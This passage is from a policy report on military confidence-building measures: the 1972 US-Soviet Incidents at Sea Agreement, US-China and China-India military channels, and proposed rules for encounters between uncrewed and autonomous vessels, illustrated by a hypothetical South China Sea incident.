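One response is to keep Russia in the talks and accept weak texts. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all take part in the CCW, and a treaty among willing states would not bring them together. Their experts learn one another's arguments and get used to common terms, which is how Johnston thinks persuasion sometimes begins. But the treaty's supporters have to wait until at least the end of 2028 while armies field the weapons. A text that covers only a few of those weapons may also be worse than none, because governments could then present everything outside its definition as permitted.

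Supporters could instead negotiate where no state has a veto, either through the General Assembly or in a separate process like the one that produced the landmine treaty. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process" just before the conference opened. Supporters could then write a strong text on their own schedule, and with 98 sympathetic states they would have enough members. But Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, and China probably would too. States that border Russia might also stay out, or leave in a crisis, as they did with the landmine treaty.

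A credible plan to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW could also strengthen the CCW. In the numerical example, Russia accepts nothing above 4 because the alternative is no mandate. If failure to agree led instead to an outside treaty that Russia disliked as much as a mandate of 6, it would accept anything up to 6 in Geneva. The plan would have this effect only if Russia minds such a treaty, and its attitude to the landmine ban suggests it might not mind much.

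Governments can also seek narrow technical arrangements outside both kinds of forum, such as rules on how uncrewed vessels behave near each other, similar to the US-Soviet naval rules of 1972. Only the states whose forces meet need to agree, and Russia can accept such rules without conceding that humanitarian law has a gap. Russia would also have a direct interest in them, because a collision in the Black Sea or the Baltic could damage its ships or start an unplanned fight.

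Such arrangements would do little for civilians, and nothing for people under drone attack in Ukraine. Russia could also cite them as proof that a treaty is unnecessary. Still, of the three options, Russia is most likely to genuinely comply with this one, because it requires a change in conduct that Russia might want anyway. A treaty among willing states would protect civilians better. Governments can pursue both while keeping a small delegation in Geneva, provided they don't delay either until the expert group reports.

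## How earlier military agreements with China and Russia have held up

Washington and Moscow have had rules for encounters between their forces for more than fifty years. Washington and Beijing have had a weaker version for almost thirty, and India and China have agreements that restrain their soldiers on a disputed land border. The American rules with Moscow worked much better than those with Beijing, although their written terms became very similar. The reasons for this difference matter for any attempt to extend such rules to military AI.

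### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other. Ships bumped each other on purpose, aircraft flew low over decks, and gunners aimed at passing vessels. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012). The United States had proposed talks two months earlier. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the heads of the two navies' delegations signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

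The rules mostly spell out good seamanship. Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, stay out of the way of the other side's formations and of ships launching aircraft, and use agreed signals when they manoeuvre close together. A ship may spy on another, but only from a safe distance. Crews may not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports incidents through naval attachés in the other's capital, and meets the other once a year to review how the agreement is working. In 1973 the two countries extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

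The agreement sets no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct, and the two sides put off the question and never settled it. The historian Richard Moss noted in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that a Russian admiral who chaired the parliament's defence committee had complained about the omission in 2016. A fixed distance is easy to measure, and Moss thought it might help a captain judge whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. But a state can also use a fixed distance to push foreign ships away from its coast, and Pedrozo expects China would try to do this.

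Pedrozo cites a retired American admiral's often-quoted figure that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, but the figure comes without a definition of an incident. The agreement also may not explain the whole decline. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents at sea had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, without an agreement, before rising again in 1970. The later fall lasted much longer, however. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

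The Middle East war of October 1973 was an early test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, without a serious incident between them.

### Why the annual review mattered

In 1980, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review meeting due in Moscow that May. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes how M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement on the grounds that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach and demand a new negotiation.

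The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The remark was self-serving, but it helps explain why the meetings survived. The officers saw themselves as sailors with a shared problem and could discuss it without defending everything their governments did.

The reviews also changed behaviour. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and saying the pilot would be punished. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler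 credits secrecy for some of this frankness. The two navies documented violations quietly and kept the meetings out of the news.

Both sides also had practical reasons to keep the agreement going. Redden and Saunders think they signed it probably most of all because they feared a clash could escalate, but also because they had begun to watch each other in similar ways and relations were improving generally. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter said privately that Moscow's naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity and skill for close encounters. By then Soviet spy ships were also working off both American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them as Soviet crews harassed American ships.

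The agreement worked less well where the two countries disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters without permission, which Moscow said they needed. The 1972 rules covered the high seas, so they could not settle the dispute. In September 1989 the two governments jointly stated that warships need no such permission, which was the American position.

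### What still operates with Russia

Russian pilots have respected the rules less since Moscow's interventions in Ukraine and Syria. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, another flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, and that November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The two navies kept talking, though they had skipped the annual review for several years at a time. They met in Rhode Island in July 2017, and in Moscow in May 2021 after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

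Winkler wrote in late 2023, well into the full-scale war in Ukraine, that the Incidents at Sea Agreement was still in place. That means neither country had withdrawn. A meeting where officers discuss recent incidents would be stronger evidence that the agreement was working.

The exchange of missile launch notices between the United States and Russia has held up better. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind between two states have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. The exchange continues even though, for the first time since 1972, no arms control agreement limits the two countries' nuclear forces. The notices reveal little that the other side's radar would not soon detect, and a country that stopped sending them would increase the risk that its own test was mistaken for an attack. The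 Open Skies Treaty required much more of both countries, and both have left it.

### A US-China forum without detailed rules

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. The American delegation, which Winkler advised, kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they suggested a Cold War. The agreement set up yearly consultations like those the United States held with the Soviets, but it had no detailed rules of conduct or system of signals.

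The two sides also wanted different things from the meetings. Redden and Saunders report that the Americans wanted to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions. Pedrozo, who served as a legal adviser in investigations under the agreement, complains that Chinese delegates used it to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance off China's coast.

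That surveillance was the main problem. It takes place largely in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing, oil and other resources. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign militaries may gather intelligence there. China considers it hostile and illegal. American officers therefore wanted to discuss how Chinese pilots should intercept surveillance flights safely, while Chinese officers questioned why the flights were there.

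On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), which collects the recollections of people involved, reports that the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to telephone the Foreign Ministry that day, but nobody would take his calls. The ministry summoned him at about nine that evening and presented five accusations and demands. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

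Some weeks earlier, Admiral Dennis Blair, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, had the defence attaché in Beijing warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying too close. He never learned whether the warning was passed on. At a seminar years later, he heard that officials in Beijing had received five conflicting reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army and the local Party. He believed the officials did not answer because they did not yet know what had happened or what to do.

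The Foreign Ministry was also negotiating about a collision it had not witnessed. Mulvenon writes in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that most analysts at the time seemed convinced that the PLA controlled what China's leaders were told about the cause, which left the ministry's negotiators little room to negotiate.

American flights stopped for about two months, then resumed with American fighter escorts close by. Blair found Chinese pilots much more disciplined from then on. Wang's death and the escorts probably did more to improve the pilots' discipline than three years of consultations had.

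### The telephone link

The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone hotline in February 2008, after years of American requests. To use it, one side must request a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. The ministries later added a notification mechanism, published by the USC US-China Institute, to encourage use of the hotline in a crisis.

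In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the USNS Impeccable, in the South China Sea. When the Americans called the crisis hotline, "No one answered. It just rang," according to a former Pentagon adviser quoted in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to talk. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but if the subject was sensitive, they would promise to check with their leaders and nothing would happen.

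The equipment worked, but the Chinese duty officers who answered had no authority to discuss anything without a political decision. A Soviet or American naval attaché, by contrast, could receive a complaint and pass it on for the next review.

### The 2014 rules

Chinese and American officers eventually agreed on detailed rules. At a meeting China hosted in Qingdao in April 2014, 21 Pacific navies endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which includes standard signals. That November the two defence ministers signed the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. The text borrows from the 1972 agreement, including its ban on mock attacks with guns or fire-control radar. A further annex in 2015 covered encounters between aircraft.

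These rules filled most of the gaps in the 1998 agreement, but dangerous encounters continued. In a Brookings Institution paper, Doshi (2020) judged that the rules were not binding and were not effective at reducing dangerous behaviour. He also noted that they did not apply to China's coast guard or its maritime militia, a force of fishing boats and other civilian vessels that works for the state.

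The gap in coverage is serious because China had already moved much of its harassment to vessels outside the navy. Of the five Chinese vessels that confronted the Impeccable, one belonged to the navy, two belonged to civilian agencies and two were commercial ships, which made the dangerous manoeuvres. Pedrozo observed in 2012 that the PLA's conduct had improved considerably since 2001, while other Chinese vessels caused most of the trouble. A rule that binds only one service can improve that service's record without reducing the overall danger.

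Winkler adds that two defence ministries signed the Chinese agreements, whereas the signatories of 1972 acted for their heads of government. China's central leadership has several times told its defence ministry to break off contacts the ministry had agreed to. He also thinks publicity makes it harder to be frank. An officer today may first learn of a pilot's misbehaviour from a video the other side posted online, and few admirals will admit a fault that their opponents are already using against them.

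### Suspension and repair

High-level contact was already poor before the crises of 2022 and 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2021) cited reports that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, one of China's most senior officers. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cut off several dialogues, including military ones. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume some of them.

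In February 2023, a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was studying the weather. Within hours of an American fighter shooting it down, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin used the telephone link to ask for his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined to talk. China's defence ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". This was clearly a situation suited to a crisis line, since the facts were in dispute and one side had just fired a missile. But nobody had died, and China lost little by refusing.

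Xi agreed to reopen the military channels when he met Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, and the two countries' top officers spoke by video that December. In September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke with General Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. CBS News' *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call to avoid miscalculation* reports that Paparo's predecessor had sought a meeting with his counterpart for three years.

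Two months later China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime working group met as planned, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. This was a small sign that lower-level talks could continue even when a dispute had stopped a ministerial meeting.

The group has met regularly since. Its session in Shanghai in April 2025 was the first working-level military meeting of President Trump's second term, and it met again in Hawaii that November, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. At the next meeting, in Honolulu in May 2026, the two sides reviewed how their forces had followed the 2014 rules. They agreed that good communication helps front-line troops behave professionally, according to the PLA Navy's account in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks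 on air and maritime safety*.

American officials describe this as a recovery. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" and that his department was repairing "a once broken" channel. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador listed four "red lines" for Washington, including Taiwan, Robson reported in Stars and Stripes.

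There are reasons for caution. Kurt Campbell, Biden's former deputy secretary of state, wrote in October 2025 that China still resisted "even basic rules of the road" (quoted in The Watch). That claim is too sweeping, given the texts of 2014 and 2015, but it shows how little he thought those texts had achieved. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study of Chinese military diplomacy, finds that senior PLA officers held far fewer meetings abroad in 2025. Most importantly, no crisis like the 2001 collision or the balloon incident has yet tested the repaired channels. Regular meetings in calm periods are useful, but like the holiday greetings for which Chinese staff answered the telephone, they do not show that China would respond in a crisis.

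### China and India

A 1996 agreement between China and India prohibits either side from opening fire or using explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, which separates their armies on the disputed Himalayan border. Under a 2005 protocol, soldiers who come face to face must show restraint, advance no further and return to their bases while their superiors consult.

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. The 2005 procedure for avoiding a fight had failed, but the rule on firearms held that night even as men were being killed, and neither government turned the clash into a wider war. In September, however, each army accused the other of firing shots near the line, the first in decades.

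The rule against firing is easier to enforce than the rule against advancing, because everyone present can tell whether a soldier has fired a gun, and a soldier who fires first can expect return fire within seconds. Whether a patrol has "advanced" depends on the position of the line, and the two governments have never agreed on where it runs. They acknowledged in the 1996 agreement that its full implementation depends on a common understanding of the line. American and Chinese officers face a similar difficulty at sea because they disagree about what foreign forces may do in the waters where they meet.

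Both armies may also have held back from using firearms partly because they wanted to avoid a war in the mountains, whatever the agreement said. But the agreement gave soldiers a shared limit that they had trained with for years. The hotlines did less, and Doshi lists India among the countries with which China has crisis lines that it rarely uses.

### Why the PLA holds back

Part of the explanation is that the Foreign Ministry cannot make commitments for the PLA, which answers to the Party, and senior officers cannot discuss a crisis with a foreign general until political leaders have settled a position. The Chinese system is therefore poorly suited to giving a quick answer to an American officer who calls in the first hour of a crisis. Blair was told that Beijing had designed a new crisis-management system after 2001, but the delays of 2009 suggest that officers still needed approval.

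Secrecy is another reason, because openness is riskier for the weaker side. It may reveal weaknesses that a stronger opponent can exploit. PLA officers worry in particular about American ships and aircraft collecting details of their submarines, air defences and electronic warfare systems, and for a long time China could not gather comparable information near the United States. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) cites scholars who find that China sees American proposals for bilateral arms control as a way to undermine its deterrent. Doshi expected the worry about exposing weakness to fade as the PLA caught up, which is plausible for ships. The worry may return with military AI, where each side is unsure how well the other's systems work.

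Beijing may sometimes want encounters to be dangerous. Redden and Saunders apply the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". If a close interception might end in a collision that nobody ordered, Washington has a reason to send fewer patrols. Rules that make interceptions safe remove that reason. A PLA officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but cared "about national security more". Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese are wary of anything that might normalise American behaviour they regard as provocative.

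An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning favours dangerous interceptions. Suppose each American patrol does Beijing 1 unit of harm through lost secrets and prestige, and a collision would do it 50. Dangerous interceptions carry a 1% chance of collision and careful ones 0.1%. If the patrols continue, the expected harm from each is 1 + (1% × 50) = 1.5 with dangerous interceptions and 1 + (0.1% × 50) = 1.05 with careful ones, so Beijing should prefer careful ones. But if dangerous interceptions make Washington give up the patrols, the harm falls to zero. Beijing therefore does better with dangerous interceptions whenever it thinks the chance of this is above 30%, because 70% of 1.5 is 1.05.

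Now suppose China sends as many patrols as the United States, and its rivals intercept them the way China intercepts American ones. Dangerous habits then add a further 0.5 to Beijing's losses for each Chinese patrol, even if the American patrols stop, while careful habits add only 0.05. Dangerous interceptions would benefit Beijing only if they had a more than 60% chance of driving the Americans away. China's interest in safe encounters therefore grows as its forces operate further from home, much as the Soviet navy's did. American flights resumed within months of the 2001 collision, so Beijing has little evidence that dangerous interceptions stop patrols.

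Beijing also uses the talks as a signal. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators in 2023 that China opened and closed communication channels to show pleasure or displeasure. Suspending a meeting is an easy way to protest and safer than sending ships. It works best against a government that badly wants the meeting. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of their own provocations.

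The United States has done some of the same things. It postponed the 1985 review with the Soviet navy by six months after the killing of an American officer in East Germany, and it cancelled the secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the balloon. Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after Russia seized Crimea. Doshi, who puts most of the blame on Beijing, also finds that Washington has been inconsistent, sometimes offering access without getting any in return and sometimes cutting off exchanges. But the United States usually kept the naval review going when it suspended other contacts with Moscow.

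### Refusals to discuss AI

The PLA's reluctance has extended to AI. Gregory Allen directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before moving to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), he disclosed that during his time at the Pentagon, it had twice asked to discuss the risks of military AI with the PLA. The PLA refused both times to put the subject on the agenda.

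Allen contrasts the PLA's refusals with China's public calls for international rules. He suggests that the PLA had little to gain by talking, because China had already earned credit abroad by calling for dialogue and the Pentagon was publishing a good deal about its own safety procedures. His account comes from one side, and the refusals do not prove that the PLA opposed every possible discussion. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had argued in the New York Times that the two countries would need more rules on AI. But Allen had direct knowledge of the requests, and the refusals fit the PLA's conduct on other subjects.

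The political position has changed since then. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to keep talking about the risks of new technologies. Kühn and Williams note that officials discussed arms control that month and met again in January 2024 with military officers present. They add that the topics reportedly included AI's role in nuclear weapons. The AI talks at the trade consultations of September 2026 and the American plan for an incident line came later.

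Civilian officials can now raise a subject that the PLA once kept off the agenda. This only partly addresses Allen's complaint, because trade negotiators cannot explain how the PLA tests a weapon or tell its crews how to treat an uncrewed ship. The maritime working group would be a more promising place to start, since the right officers already meet there twice a year to discuss encounters.

### What made measures last

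The table compares five measures by who runs them, what they cover and whether both sides have similar reasons to fear a failure.

| Measure | Run by | Scope | Similar exposure to harm | Record under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement | Navies | Conduct on and over the high seas | Yes | Held well in the Cold War, less well since 2014 |
| US-Russian launch notices | Risk reduction centres | One type of event | Yes | Continued during the war in Ukraine |
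| US-China maritime talks and encounter rules | Defence ministries | Safety, with disputes over surveillance and Taiwan | Weak at first, growing | Interrupted, then resumed |
| US-China defence telephone link | Defence ministries, with political approval | Any crisis | Weak at first, growing | Calls unanswered or refused |
| China-India border agreements | Armies | Conduct near the line | Yes | Rule on firearms mostly held, rule on restraint failed |

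Five cases are too few to establish which feature mattered most, especially since the Incidents at Sea Agreement had nearly all of them. But the comparison does make some explanations less likely. Warm relations may help states conclude an agreement, as they did in 1972, but they do not seem necessary to sustain one, since the launch notices have continued through the worst period in American-Russian relations for decades. Binding law is not enough to sustain an agreement, since the United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty.

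It seems to help when naval officers run these agreements themselves, because officers who will meet again at sea gain from solving each other's problems. The Soviet navy also gained prestige at home because it was the only Soviet service with such a relationship with its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders doubted in 2012 that the Chinese navy would gain in the same way, because confronting American ships brought it prestige and funding. Officers also need their leaders' support. The Soviet and American admirals could speak freely because their leaders had endorsed the arrangement, so Winkler recommends that the American and Chinese presidents sign a new agreement at a summit.

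Regular meetings are most useful when neither side has to decide each year whether to hold one. Cifrino used a violation to argue for meeting in 1980, while Beijing responded to a crisis in 2023 by declining to talk. A fixed schedule is easier to defend at home when the scope is narrow, because a government can say that it is discussing collisions and conceding nothing else. A narrow scope also makes it harder for a delegation to shift the discussion to Taiwan.

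Even a well-run forum may achieve little unless both sides stand to be harmed by an accident, because otherwise one side can gain from the other's fear of one. Redden and Saunders predicted in 2012 that China's interests might shift over the next ten to fifteen years as its navy grew and became more active far from home. That period is now ending. China had no aircraft carrier in service when they wrote and now has three, and its crews increasingly operate where foreign forces can follow and crowd them. The meetings have been steadier since 2024, perhaps because Beijing has begun to see safe encounters as protection for its own sailors, or perhaps because it wants calmer relations with Washington for a while.

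## Rules for encounters between uncrewed and autonomous systems

An American carrier group left San Diego in October 2026 with an uncrewed ship, the Seahawk, among its escorts. It was the first carrier group to deploy with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). The Seahawk was unarmed when the navy received it in 2021, but the navy has not released details of its equipment for this voyage. Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, told an army conference, "Imagine having more guns out there." A Chinese captain who meets the ship will have to guess both whether it is armed and what it will do next.

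### Orders, faults and lost links

Suppose an uncrewed vessel swerves towards a foreign warship. Its operators may have ordered the turn, its software may have handled an unusual situation badly, a part may have failed, or somebody may have jammed its radio link. These all look the same from the warship's bridge, and the vessel has no crew to ask. Its owners may not know the cause either. In CNAS's 2021 report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note that people have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do.

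Software cannot judge a tense situation as a crew would, and nobody can recall a craft that has lost its radio link. Remote pilots only partly solve this, because they see much less than a crew would even when the link works. Navies still have a strong reason to build craft that can keep operating without a link. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander, argues in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that China and the United States would attack each other's communications in a war, so their craft will need some autonomy to remain useful.

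Shugart concedes that few major wars have begun by accident, but he worries more about speed. In missile combat at sea, the side that lands the first effective attack is likely to win, so a commander who thinks an attack has begun has little time to find out whether a fault was the cause.

### Limiting conduct instead of numbers

Kühn and Williams propose "behavioral arms control", meaning informal initiatives that reduce military risk by addressing the actions, rather than the capabilities, that can lead to escalation. Such an initiative might limit how close drone ships may come to another navy's vessels, but not how many drone ships each navy owns.

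The approach is informal, so governments can make joint or separate declarations without a treaty, as Washington and Moscow did when they cut their tactical nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War. It centres on responsible behaviour, which means avoiding conduct that most militaries would consider destabilising. It covers several fields of warfare and is open to countries beyond the great powers. In this report, a rule about how drone ships pass each other counts as a confidence-building measure.

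The approach suits uncrewed systems because other states can observe their conduct but not their code. Kühn and Williams acknowledge a weakness, which is that somebody has to decide which behaviour is responsible. They cite research suggesting that powerful states favour informal arrangements because these constrain them less. China has reason to raise this objection to American proposals. The objection applies less to a rule that states a distance in metres than to a promise to act responsibly, because the rule leaves less for the stronger side to interpret.

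### The autonomous-incidents proposal

Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for craft in the air and at sea. It need not be legally binding, but states would probably have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. Besides the US-Soviet naval rules of 1972, Horowitz and Scharre drew on prize law, which began in the 12th century and regulated which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, and what a captor owed to the crew. Governments could not direct their warships and privateers once they were at sea, so they relied on rules that captains knew in advance. An autonomous craft without a radio link can't be directed remotely either, so it would also have to rely on rules set in advance.

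Ideally the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a state that broke one would hurt itself. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Prize law stopped being self-enforcing in the First World War, because submarines could obey it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack. Uncrewed craft should therefore be able to follow any rule written for them without becoming easy targets.

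The 2024 CNAS report turned the idea into specific provisions. Its main criterion for possible rules is whether the other side can check compliance. The other side can observe a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and in some cases its weapons, but it cannot readily check whether a person is steering the craft or what would make it open fire.

That casts doubt on one of Horowitz and Scharre's suggestions, a "shoot-second" posture in which autonomous craft fire only if fired on. If every state adopted it, no autonomous craft would start a fight. The posture suits uncrewed craft because a government that loses one to the first shot loses no lives. But a state's promise to follow it depends on the craft's software, and a rival could test that promise only by attacking the craft or waiting for a crisis.

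### What each rule would require

The least intrusive rules would settle who gives way and how much room to leave. Following them would reveal almost nothing, because any nearby ship can already measure a craft's movements. A larger distance gives a captain more time to think. At 20 knots, a vessel covers 500 metres in about 50 seconds and two kilometres in a little over three minutes.

But a larger distance also makes it easier to block a passage with uncrewed vessels. If all ships had to stay 500 metres from every uncrewed vessel, ten such vessels in a row could close a channel ten kilometres wide. If the distance were two kilometres, three could do it. One solution is to require only the uncrewed vessel to keep its distance, while crewed ships owe it just ordinary good seamanship. Crewed ships could then force it away by approaching it, which would favour whichever navy had more of them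 nearby. Close to China that is usually the Chinese navy, so Beijing might like this version better than Washington would.

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss signals, such as paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts, that would show how autonomous a craft is. Fighter pilots already tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. That signal is credible because the rival can see the missiles, but a state could put a light meaning "autonomous" on any craft. The label might also become wrong within minutes. The charity Founders Pledge helped pay for the work on the 2024 report, and its account of a workshop on a draft, *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, says many remotely piloted craft will probably have autonomous functions that switch on when communications fail. This is partly why the report treats remotely piloted and autonomous craft together.

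Marking can also expose a craft to attack. A rival who knows that nobody is on board, and that no person is in control, may feel freer to ram it, jam it or provoke it to study its programming. This is a strong objection to marks that show the degree of autonomy, but a weaker one to marks that show only that a vessel is uncrewed, since another ship may be able to see that anyway. Marking a vessel as uncrewed would warn other captains not to expect a reply from its bridge. CNAS's proposal that each side provide working radio frequencies for its uncrewed craft would be even more useful, because captains could then reach the operators.

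A state giving advance notice would tell other militaries where and when its uncrewed craft will operate, and whom to contact about them. This would reveal something about its patrol plans, though a notice need not include routes. A state could abuse the system by issuing permanent notices for huge areas to discourage others from entering, or by treating a rival's notice as a request for permission. Notice would also be incomplete, since small craft are easy to hide and outsiders could not confirm how many were present. Even within one country, operators do not always give notice. In July 2026 the US Coast Guard urged them to notify port authorities after it found several uncrewed operations near major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated with it, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026).

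States could instead declare some areas off limits to autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Compliance would be fairly easy to observe for craft that show up on radar. But the most dangerous waters are often those that several states claim, and a government that keeps its craft out may seem to weaken its own claim. A ban covering exclusive economic zones would also give China part of what it wants in its dispute with Washington over surveillance. Shugart's War on the Rocks article *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a more modest version, in which either military could announce during a crisis that uncrewed craft in a certain area would be unarmed. Such an announcement should bind only the side that makes it until the other agrees, because otherwise a navy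 could draw a zone around its rival's patrol route.

A duty of recall would require each owner to keep a way to stop its craft and to program them to behave safely if the link fails, for instance by stopping or heading home on a steady course. Shugart also proposes a signal to announce that a craft has "gone rogue". Both ideas are open to abuse. A rival who knows that a craft stops when it loses contact could jam its link and capture it, so the duty needs to come with a ban on jamming, which the 2024 report also recommends. A government could send a craft to harass a ship, broadcast the signal and blame a fault. Making owners pay for any damage, whatever the cause, would at least make such false alarms expensive.

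Recovery rules would cover craft that break down or drift away. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. A recovery rule could require the finder to report the craft, leave it unopened and return it by a fixed date. The owner would have to claim the craft, which it might not want to do if the craft was spying. Nobody could prove that the finder had not copied the data first, so the rule would do more to prevent a public quarrel over custody than to protect secrets.

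### An encounter in the South China Sea

The workshop that Founders Pledge describes included a crisis game set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both had deployed many autonomous systems. The example below follows a single encounter in that setting, with invented details.

An unarmed American uncrewed ship is patrolling near a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. A Chinese frigate approaches to look at it. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether the ship is armed and calls it by radio, but gets no answer because its operators are using another frequency. Jamming from a nearby exercise then cuts the operators' link to the ship. Its software steers around a fishing boat, and the turn points the ship straight at the frigate from 600 metres away. At 20 knots it will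 arrive in about a minute. The captain knows that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive drone boats, and opens fire.

The Chinese captain reports the uncrewed American ship's turn as an attempted attack. The American operators report that a Chinese frigate destroyed their ship moments after jamming it. Both reports are sincere, and each makes the other side look like the aggressor. A Chinese tug takes the wreck away. Beijing must either disown a captain who believed the frigate was in danger or defend the shooting. It defends the shooting and demands an end to the patrols. Washington fears that accepting the loss would invite more attacks, so it demands the wreck and sends a destroyer with the next patrol, which puts hundreds of sailors at risk.

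Now suppose both navies follow three rules. Uncrewed ships keep two kilometres away from crewed warships, an uncrewed ship that loses its link stops and broadcasts a warning, and neither side boards or keeps the other's craft. The table shows what happens at each step.

| Step | With the three rules | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The captain still does not know whether the ship is armed | No |
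| Loss of the link | The ship broadcasts a warning and begins to slow down | Yes |
| The turn | The ship still avoids the fishing boat and points at the frigate, but from two kilometres away | Partly |
| The captain's choice | The captain has at least three minutes and an explanation, and can move away and watch | Yes, if the captain believes the warning |
| Recovery | The frigate waits nearby until an American vessel collects the ship | Yes |
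| Beijing's decision | It protests against the patrol, but has no shooting to defend | Partly |
| Washington's decision | It repairs the ship and continues patrolling, with no loss to answer | Partly |
| The claims to the reef | Each government keeps its position | No |

The captain's choice matters most, and it depends on past experience. If American ships have broadcast the warning before and then carried on spying, the captain may ignore it and fire. The rules help when both governments want to avoid a clash. They do little when one wants to cause an incident, so they would also fail if Beijing had ordered the jamming to seize the ship.

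### Whether existing rules are enough

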